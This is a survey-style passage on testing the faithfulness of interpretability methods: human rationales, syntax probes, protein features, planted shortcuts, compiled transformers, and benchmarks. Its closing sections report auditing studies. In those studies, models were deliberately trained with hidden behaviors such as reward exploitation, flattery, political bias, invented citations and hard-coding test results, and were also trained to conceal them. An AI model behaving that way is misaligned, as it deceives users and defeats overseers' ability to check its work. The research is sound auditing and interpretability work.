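Electrocardiograms contain a natural suppressor. When a patient breathes or moves, the whole trace can drift up or down. The voltage on the ST segment is then the true shift plus the drift, while the voltage on a flat stretch between beats is the drift alone. A network that detects ischemia well should subtract the flat-stretch voltage from the ST voltage. A faithful plain-gradient map would give both places equal importance, but a score based on a mask over the ST segment would count half of that importance as a mistake.

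## Where experts can supply a reference for a language model

Many questions about language models have no counterpart to the cardiologist's sign, because the models handle open-ended text and no guideline lists which words should count as evidence. For other questions, readers can mark the words that justify a label, linguists can annotate grammar, and biologists have annotated the proteins and genomes that some language models learn from. Each kind of annotation could serve as a reference, though not equally well.

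### What makes the cardiologist's sign strong

The sign for first-degree AV block, a PR interval longer than 200 ms, is a good reference for four reasons. Cardiologists wrote the rule down in advance, so nobody could adjust it to fit a saliency map. The sign has a location on the trace that a mask can cover. It defines the condition, so any recording correctly labeled as first-degree AV block must contain it. Cardiologists also agree on the rule, even if two of them mark different patches on the same recording.

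Whether the evidence defines the correct output matters most for faithfulness. If it does, a model that stays accurate on varied cases probably uses that evidence or something closely tied to it. A model can do well without evidence that only tends to accompany the correct output.

| Possible reference | Written in advance | Has a location | Defines the correct output | Experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
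| PR interval, for AV block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the rule |
| Words that readers mark as the reason for a label | No, readers mark each text separately | Yes | Rarely | Depends on the task |
| Subject of a sentence, for the form of its verb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotated sites in a protein or genome | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |

### Words that readers mark as the reason

A human rationale is the set of words an annotator marks as the reason for a text's label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven English datasets with such markings. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, checking a claim against Wikipedia, and deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

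To measure how well annotators agree, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Like normalized coverage, kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. It ranged from 0.62 for two of the question-answering datasets to 0.85 for the Wikipedia claims, and DeYoung and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial or better. The 0.85 comes from only 24 documents, however, and the figures for three datasets are inflated because each annotator was compared with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The one dataset that medical doctors annotated, a collection of clinical trial reports, has no agreement figure because no second doctor marked the same reports.

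Agreement is lower on tasks that require more judgment. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, for several tasks, including 0.84 for sentiment and 0.46 for hate speech. Even the 0.84 is probably too high, since two people were checking rationales that a language model had proposed, which is easier than marking a text unaided. For claims about climate change, three annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.36 in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024).

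### Deleting the marked words

Agreement with a rationale shows that a map highlights what a reader would, so DeYoung and colleagues added two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation highlights:

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words a model relied on should make it less confident. Sufficiency should be low, because those words should support the prediction without the rest of the text.

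Suppose that a film review calls the acting superb and the plot gripping. A reader marks "superb" and "gripping", and an attribution map gives these two words its highest scores, so the map matches the rationale perfectly. The model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full review and 0.87 without the two words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03, so the model hardly needed them. Running the model on the two words alone helps to explain why:

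| Probability with only the two words | Sufficiency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.02 | The words are enough, but the rest of the review supports the same label |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | The model relies on something else, such as the name of a popular director |

In the first case, the map may be right about these words, although a map that highlighted other favorable words might be equally accurate. In the second case, the map is probably wrong about the model, even though it matches the reader perfectly. A drop of 0.03 also needs to be compared with the drop from removing other pairs of words, since any pair might cause one as large.

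DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words on networks built around BERT, an early language model. They used the gradient, LIME, and attention, which is the set of weights the network uses to average its internal representations of the words. The table gives the results for two datasets. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the words people marked rank above the others.

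| | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: agreement | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On the film reviews and two of the other datasets, agreement ranks the three methods in the reverse order to comprehensiveness. On the sentence pairs, the two measures give the same order. Whether agreement seems misleading or a good guide therefore depends on which dataset a researcher uses. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it works by removing words, much as the test does.

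A saliency map could match human rationales perfectly and still score poorly, because those rationales may not be sufficient or comprehensive for the model being tested. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) calls it a contradiction to use human rationales as a gold standard while also measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Both measures on larger language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured agreement with human rationales and faithfulness on newer models. To measure faithfulness, they kept only the fifth of a text that a map ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of equal size. A map's win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less of the prediction than the map's selection did. On sentence pairs, they found no detectable correlation between win rate and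 overlap with human rationales for GPT-2, DeepSeek or Mistral (absolute value below 0.04 for each).

Several limitations weaken this result. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a correlation smaller than 0.14, and noise in either measure pushes the correlation towards zero. A typical example has about 16 words, so a fifth of it is only three words and the overlap score is coarse. GPT-2 also chose the right answer only 31% of the time with the standard prompt, which is about chance on a task with three possible answers. A model that performs at chance has not learned to use the evidence people mark, so we would not expect a faithful map of the model to match their marks.

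The faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the rest of the text, just as it did for ECGs. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model gives a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. When every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, the model's score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. When random words from other texts fill the gaps, the model's score is 0.61 and the preserved share falls to 39%. Switching from deletion to random words also lowered the win rate of Llama 3.2's attention maps on sentence pairs from 86.4% to 42.6%, which is worse than random.

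Brandl and Eberle asked four models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, to list the words that supported their answers. Agreement with human annotators was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews but only 0.12 to 0.24 on the climate claims. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.36, so the best model was not far behind them.

They then masked words in film reviews and in news articles about forced labor. Masking the words a model had listed reduced its confidence in the correct answer at least as quickly as masking the words people had marked. At first, it also reduced confidence faster than masking the top words from LRP or Gradient × Input. But the comparison favored the listed words, because the researchers tested the maskings and put the most damaging words first, while words from the attribution methods stayed in the order those methods ranked them. When the listed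 words were masked in random order, the effect was much weaker.

LRP and Gradient × Input often gave the most importance to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text. No reader would highlight this marker, since it has no meaning, but the models need it for internal processing. Scoring these maps against human rationales could therefore penalize them for being faithful to the model.

Law resembles cardiology in having trained experts and written rules. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a BERT-type classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Of the several methods they used to extract rationales, MaRC had the best scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, well above random selection. It searches for short passages that preserve the prediction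 when kept and weaken it when removed. But a legal expert read its passages from ten cases and judged that those from seven neither supported a finding of violation nor were enough to reach one. Many were sentence fragments or dates.

The classifier may have relied on such fragments, in which case the passages were faithful but unconvincing. However, MaRC chooses passages by the same properties that the two scores measure, so it should score well on both. When the researchers removed words and retrained the classifier, MaRC was no longer the best method.

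The legal reference is also less definite than the PR interval. The written right to a fair trial doesn't specify which sentences in a description of the facts show that a trial was unfair. Experts have to decide that case by case, and *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) found that their markings agreed only weakly.

Plausibility and faithfulness can appear more closely linked when whole models are compared. *LExT* (2025) tested explanations of answers to medical questions and found that Llama and Gemma scored well on both measures, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored poorly on both. This may be because more capable models do better on both, so it doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

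### Grammar as a reference

Grammar provides a reference as strong as the PR interval, at least for simple rules. In "The letters from the lawyer were late", the verb has to agree with "letters", not with the nearer noun "lawyer". The rule existed long before language models, picks out a particular word, and determines the correct verb form. Competent speakers rarely disagree about it.

The rule also allows an experiment like moving the P wave in an ECG. Changing "letters" to "letter" should switch the model's preference from "were" to "was". Changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" is the control and should make no difference. If the preference changes with the second noun instead, the model has learned the shortcut of matching the verb to the nearest noun, and a map that highlights "letters" is misleading.

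Linguists also annotate structure that no single word shows. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. Researchers look for this structure inside a language model with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the larger model's internal activity. The linear classifier behind a concept activation vector is one such probe.

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains information about the tree, but the model may not use that information. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probes, which test whether a property is present, from causal probes, which test how the model uses it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) notes that a correlational probe can succeed by learning the grammatical task itself.

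In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are better at grammar when a probe can more easily read syntax trees from them. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each of 32 models and scored each probe mainly by the share of the tree's links it recovered. They measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

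None of the probes significantly predicted a model's overall grammar score. The best-known kind accounted for about 5% of the variation between models. On subject-verb agreement, where the link between subject and verb should matter most, the relationship was slightly negative and not significant. For some of the hardest pairs, Agarwal and colleagues also compared whether the probe found the critical link in the acceptable sentence with whether the model got the pair right. The two results matched 40% to 60% of the time. If a probe finds the link in half the sentences, the two would match 50% of the time by chance.

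They also trained a control probe to recover how similar words are in meaning, which has little to do with sentence structure. Its score correlated strongly with success on one of the grammar tasks, so a correlation between a syntax probe and a single task is weak evidence that the model uses the tree.

The study shows that probe accuracy is a poor measure of what a model can do with grammar. It doesn't show that the models ignore syntax. With only 32 models, many with similar grammar scores, a modest relationship between probe accuracy and those scores would be hard to detect. Finding out which grammatical information a model uses requires changing its internal activity.

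*What if This Modified That?* (2021) describes such an intervention. In its example, "wearing my pajamas" could describe either "I" or "the elephant", and a probe reads from the model's activity which one the phrase modifies. The researcher alters the activity until the probe gives the other reading, then runs the rest of the model and checks whether its answer to "Who wore the pajamas?" changes too. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), this kind of change affected the output of a standard BERT model, but earlier work did not find this effect in a version trained to answer questions. The question-answering model may not have used the sentence's structure, or it may have stored the structure in more than one place, so that altering one copy had no effect.

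Evidence for simpler rules is more direct. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews an experiment on an older type of network, in which a probe predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. Adjusting the activity the probe had identified made the network choose the correct verb form more often, so the network must have been using that activity.

### Annotated proteins and genomes

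A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists have already annotated many of these chains. Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database, lists the exact positions of binding sites, structural motifs and other features, which researchers can use as a reference.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared these annotations with the internal activity of ESM-2, a protein language model. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity x as a sum of a few features:

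x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is feature i's fixed direction, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Most of the fᵢ are zero at any one position. In the small version of ESM-2 they studied, each layer has 320 neurons, which the autoencoder turned into 10,240 features.

A feature matched an annotation if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's active positions that carry the annotation, with recall, the share of the annotation that the feature finds:

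F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Up to 2,548 features per layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 biological concepts, while the neurons covered 15. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2, so the exact count is uncertain. Simon and Zou also applied the weight-randomization check used for heatmaps. When they shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched any of the complex biological concepts, so the matches depend on what the model learned.

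The count depends on a lenient definition of recall. One feature is active at only two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its ordinary recall is 0.011, so its F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a whole domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. Like the pointing game, this definition rewards a single hit in the right region.

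Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the reference, similar to the omission of the T wave from the textbook list for left bundle branch block. One feature marked a pattern called a Nudix box in a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists none, but another database confirmed that the pattern is there.

DNA models have similar features. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, and ScienceBlog reports that some of its features match the exon-intron structure of genes. Another feature responds to prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on many genomes. In some it was active only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature averaged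 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2.

Evo 2's autoencoder has 32,768 features, so a match found and displayed on the same data can also arise by chance. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) therefore describes the features it found as candidate associations.

### Why a matching feature may go unused

A binding site is a fact about the protein, but ESM-2 predicts amino acids, and no rule makes the binding site part of the correct answer. A protein annotation is therefore not tied to the model's output in the way the PR interval is tied to a diagnosis. ESM-2 could represent binding sites because they help its predictions, or as a by-product of something else it computes.

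To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers can subtract fᵢ · dᵢ from its activity and let the later layers run as usual, a procedure called ablation. If g is the gradient of the output score S with respect to the activity, the score falls by approximately

ΔS ≈ fᵢ · (g · dᵢ)

A match with an annotation concerns only the first factor, fᵢ, which shows when the feature is active. The second factor, g · dᵢ, measures how strongly the later layers respond to the feature's direction. If g · dᵢ is 0.4, removing a feature with an activity of 5 lowers the score by about 2. If it is zero, removing the feature changes almost nothing, however closely the feature's activity follows the binding sites. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this distinction by separately removing the features a probe uses, the features the output is sensitive to, and an equal number of random features.

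Simon and Zou tested how features affect the model's predictions only for a simple pattern. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position. When they increased the activity of features that follow this pattern at one glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Altering features that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the altered position. The later layers can clearly respond to the pattern features, but the experiment doesn't establish how much those features matter in normal use, and it didn't cover binding sites.

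A broader test supports the annotations. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) switched off 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. The scores of outputs related to a feature's annotation fell by 0.116 on average, 23 times as much as the scores of other outputs. The effect was specific but small, reducing the odds of a related output by only about 11%.

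A feature can also affect a model's answer without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 that respond to a particular name when it is the indirect object of a sentence, such as "Anna" in "Tom gave the book to Anna". Removing one feature made the model less confident in that name and had almost no effect on other names. But the model still chose the right name in 98% of the prompts with fifteen of these features removed at once, so other parts of the model must carry the same information.

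### Questions that have no reference

Many of the most important questions about language models concern plans, motives and honesty, and experts have no equivalent of the PR interval for answering them. For example, anyone can check whether two lines written by a model rhyme, but experts have no rule for determining whether the model chose the rhyming word before it began the second line, or where in its activity such a plan would be.

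Experts can often supply a reference for whether a model's statement is true, but not for whether it is honest. An expert can establish that a statement about a drug is false, but marking words in it can't show whether it is a mistake or a lie, because that depends on what the model represents as true.

People cannot supply a reliable reference for motives, even their own. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. An annotator who explains why a model refused a request has even less evidence, since many different internal processes could produce the same refusal.

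The reasoning that many models write before they answer cannot serve as the reference either. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such text can validly lead to the answer without being the computation that produced it. Using it would assume that the model's account is faithful, which is what the test is meant to check. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that ordinary tasks have an external correct answer, whereas faithfulness depends on the model's internal decision pathways. Researchers can know those pathways in advance only if they build them into the model.

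## Language models built so that the answer is known

Researchers can build an answer into a language model by fixing the words it has to use, the steps it has to carry out, or only its final behavior. Fixing the words or steps allows a strict test of an explanation, but mostly in small or artificial networks. Researchers can fix the behavior of large chat models, but they still don't know how a model produces that behavior.

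### Marker words that decide the label

Classifiers that judge film reviews sometimes learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts of this kind to find out which attribution methods would reveal them. They added made-up marker words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments, one marker for label 0 and another for label 1, in three ways:

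- **Single word:** the marker alone determines the label.
- **Word in context:** the marker determines the label only if another special word is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To make a training example, the researchers inserted the markers at random positions in a real text and gave it the label that the markers indicated. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single markers into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a network could not do well by relying on one word.

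The networks had to use the markers, because nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on new texts that contained the shortcut, which is chance, while the networks trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on the same texts. This is stronger evidence of what a network relies on than the artifact planted in ECGs provides, since that network also kept using other evidence.

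The score is precision, the share of a map's top-ranked words that are markers. Only the top word counts for the single-word shortcut, and the top two count for the others. A method that always finds only one word of a pair scores 0.5.

Text requires a step that ECGs don't. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so the gradient for a word is also a vector and has to be reduced to one score. The score depends on the method used. If a word has the derivatives 3 and −3, their average is 0, but the length of the vector, √(3² + 3²), is about 4.2. The table gives precision on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

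| | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

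The length of the gradient finds nearly every marker in BERT but only about half of each pair in the LSTM. Gradient × Input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Integrated Gradients also depends on the baseline, scoring 0.71 on BERT's single markers with a placeholder word, as in the table, but 0.29 with zeros.

A method that finds an easy shortcut may miss a harder one. On longer film reviews, Gradient × Input found every single marker in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the marker depended on context. Bastings and colleagues therefore advise developers to test methods on the kind of shortcut they suspect, in the kind of network they use.

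The results come from one training run per network. The protocol also has no check for false alarms like those Clark and colleagues found with watermarks, where maps highlight a marker that the network never learned to use. A planted marker fully determines the label, whereas a natural cue usually only makes a label more or less likely, so the network may rely on the natural cue less and a map may show it less clearly.

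### Sentences that differ only in gender

Ordinary words can also serve as the planted evidence. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) contains female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books. For example, "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". A classifier has to identify the version, and the reference explanation consists of the words that changed. The trained BERT classifiers were about 99% accurate.

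The score is coverage, as in the ECG studies, with the changed words as the mask. Integrated Gradients scored highest among the eight attribution methods on every version of BERT, but a baseline that ignores the network beat all eight. The baseline scores each word by how strongly it varies with the label across the dataset, much like the chi-square test that did well on bundle branch block.

This baseline does well partly because the reference treats an input as important only if it is statistically related to the label, a rule that Haufe and colleagues also defend. Wilming and colleagues accept that this is only one possible goal for an explanation and don't expect any method to reach it perfectly.

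A harder version of the task changes only the words for the subject, so the sentence above becomes "He touches the heart of his aunt". Most methods then assign less than a quarter of the total importance to the changed words. Some of the rest may be correctly placed, because the network needs the other words to determine whether "he" or "aunt" is the subject.

Nearly all the methods did better on a small network with a single attention layer, trained only on these sentences, than on BERT. Wilming and colleagues think BERT's maps are worse because BERT learned gender stereotypes in its earlier training. They may be right, but the small network is also much simpler, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

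### Transformers that follow a known program

Planted words determine what a network reads but not how it uses those words. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that determines the whole computation by turning a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A researcher writes the program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The researcher can then check an interpretability method's findings about the transformer against the program.

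Compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and store each concept in its own place, whereas trained networks tend to store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers also often have more layers than they need and unusually large internal representations. A method could do well on them just by finding the nonzero weights.

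In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) produced more realistic models by training transformers to imitate compiled ones. They assigned each step of the compiled program to one part of the new transformer. Then, for many pairs of inputs, they ran the program on one input but replaced the result of one step with that step's result on the other input. They made the same replacement in the assigned part of the transformer and adjusted its weights until the two outputs matched.

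With that procedure, parts with no assigned step can still contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also replacing the activity of those parts and penalizing the transformer whenever its output changed. They continued training until the transformers passed both tests on every held-out example. The collection has 86 transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on the task of completing sentences with the right name.

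The true connections between parts are known, so a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random true connection above a random false one. On the 16 main transformers, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts can be switched off. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two, but they used circuits (the sets of parts and connections that carry out a task) that researchers had worked out by hand and that may have been incomplete. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, did poorly, but a version based on Integrated Gradients did about as well as ACDC.

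The training may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their transformers had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfection, and suspect that this put the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. They also concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct. The output sometimes changed when they set unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping in activity from another input, though they point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

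These transformers are tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that they are useful as a minimum standard, since a method that cannot find a simple circuit in them will not find a complicated one in a large language model. That argument works only when the method fails for a reason that would also apply to the large model, and unusually small gradients may not be such a reason.

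### Swapping one value between two prompts

Researchers can't look up the true circuit of a language model trained on ordinary text, but they can propose a mechanism and predict what should happen if they alter one of its internal values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea. Its main tool is the interchange intervention, the same replacement that Gupta and colleagues used for training, applied here to a model that has already been trained.

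Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, by carrying a one. A method claims that certain features of the model's activity hold the carry. The test uses the prompts "17 + 25 =" and "30 + 47 =":

1. Work out both sums by the hypothesis. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
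2. Work out 17 + 25 again with the carry from the other prompt. The tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the predicted answer is 32.
3. Run the language model on "30 + 47 =" and save the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry.
4. Run the model on "17 + 25 =", overwrite the same features with the saved values, and let the later layers finish.
5. Check whether the model answers 32.

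The predicted answer is wrong for both prompts, so the model is unlikely to give it unless the features do what the method claims. Other answers are also informative:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 32 | The features hold the carry |
| 42 | The features don't hold the carry, or the model also stores it elsewhere |
| 64 | The features hold the second number, so the model adds 17 and 47 |
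| 77 | The features hold the entire answer to the other prompt |

The benchmark repeats this for many pairs of prompts:

Interchange intervention accuracy = pairs with the predicted answer / all pairs

In some pairs, both sums have the same carry, so swapping it should change nothing. A method that picks features with no effect therefore still gets these pairs right.

Part of the benchmark comes from RAVEL, an earlier dataset about cities that tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a city from the others. If researchers take the features for "continent" from a prompt about Tokyo and insert them into a prompt about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. Swapping all the activity would change the language answer too, so it fails the test.

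The table gives the accuracy for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers, on a multiple-choice science test, on addition and on the cities.

| Accuracy (%) | Position of the right choice | Carry | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 74 | 54 | 75 |
| Selected neurons | 69 | 47 | 68 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 | 38 | 64 |
| All the activity at that point | 47 | 35 | 53 |

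Distributed alignment search looks for directions in the model's activity that produce the predicted answers when swapped. Mueller and colleagues trained it on the same measure they used to score it, though with different pairs of prompts, and this gave it an advantage. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without a hypothesis about the task, and selecting among those features worked no better than selecting among ordinary neurons.

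The low scores for the carry may mean that the methods missed it or that the model adds numbers in some other way. In Gemma 2, which reads numbers one digit at a time, no method did better than chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may contain no carry. A low score would count against the method in a compiled transformer, because the researcher knows that the step exists, but in a natural model it may count against the hypothesis instead.

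The benchmark also scores whole circuits, by how much of the model's behavior a circuit reproduces when everything outside it receives activity from another prompt:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the other prompt. A circuit that behaves exactly like the whole model has an f of 1. The benchmark scores a method by averaging the distance of f from 1 over the method's circuits at many sizes, so a lower score is better.

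A method whose circuits reproduce a model's behavior may still miss the true connections. The most direct method swaps each connection separately and measures the effect. On the name-completion task, its circuits in GPT-2 had an average distance of 0.02, the best result for that model, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But on a transformer trained to follow a known circuit for the same task, it ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time, worse than the 44% for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which misses their combined effects. The two results come from different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but the failure could be detected only because the true circuit was known.

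In a shared task later that year, outside teams tried to beat these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains from averaging several methods and from dropping connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Circuits built by dropping these connections were among the best on most tasks, but they did worse than an older method on multiple-choice questions about colors, where their average distance for Llama 3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the older method.

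One team also improved the search for internal values by allowing non-linear combinations of neurons. This might eventually find a carry that the simpler methods missed. But a match becomes weaker evidence as the search gains freedom, because the search may push the model towards the predicted answer in a way that the model never uses by itself.

### Auditing models with a hidden behavior

Developers of large chat models mostly want to find behavior they don't know about. To practice, researchers train a model to have a particular objective or habit and ask auditors who haven't been told about it to find it. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and three of four auditing teams discovered it.

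People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which can start fresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The four versions for each behavior combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

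The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This standard is lenient, so each success rate is best compared with the agent's rate when it could only chat with the model.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with help | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with help | 53.2 |
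| Starting the model's reply, with help | 51.6 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

The three best tools make the model continue a plain text, write what a user might say next, or continue a reply that someone else has begun. None of them uses the model's internals. "With help" means that another language model supplied many varied prompts. Without this help, these tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

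Honesty steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, meant to make its answers more honest. The steered models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

The value of tools that read a model's activity depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Some models learned it from invented documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. On the document-trained models with the weaker training not to confess, the five tools that read or alter activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, which also penalized revealing answers, the tools lowered the rate by more than three points.

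Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case, a document-trained model biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this bias by chatting with the model in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight when it used sparse autoencoder features about governance and regulation to guide its questions. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

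### Knowing what a model does but not how

The answer key for each of these models is a sentence, such as "it flatters the user", and an auditor who writes that sentence is counted as right however they arrived at it. Text completion with help succeeded on 86.6% of the runs with document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits how those models learned, since continuing plain text resembles reading the documents. An auditor can use the tool to find out what researchers taught a model without learning how the model produces the behavior.

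A tool can also show something relevant and get no credit because the agent doesn't follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

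| Construction | What researchers know | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Planted words | Which words the network needs | How it combines them |
| Compiled program | Every step and its location | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Training to follow a circuit | Which part carries each step | How each part computes its step |
| Interchange intervention on a natural model | Which answer the hypothesis predicts | Whether other mechanisms predict it too |
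| Hidden behavior | What the model learned to do | Which internal features cause it |

Auditing games therefore test whether a tool helps someone discover a behavior, not whether its account of the model's internal workings is faithful. To test faithfulness with the same models, researchers could remove the features that a tool identifies as causing the behavior and check whether the behavior disappears while the model's other abilities stay intact.

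### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

A planted behavior may leave traces that one that develops during ordinary training wouldn't. When researchers train a model intensively on one narrow topic, that topic can show up in its activity even on unrelated texts. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models and say that naturally developed behaviors may be more diffuse and harder to find.

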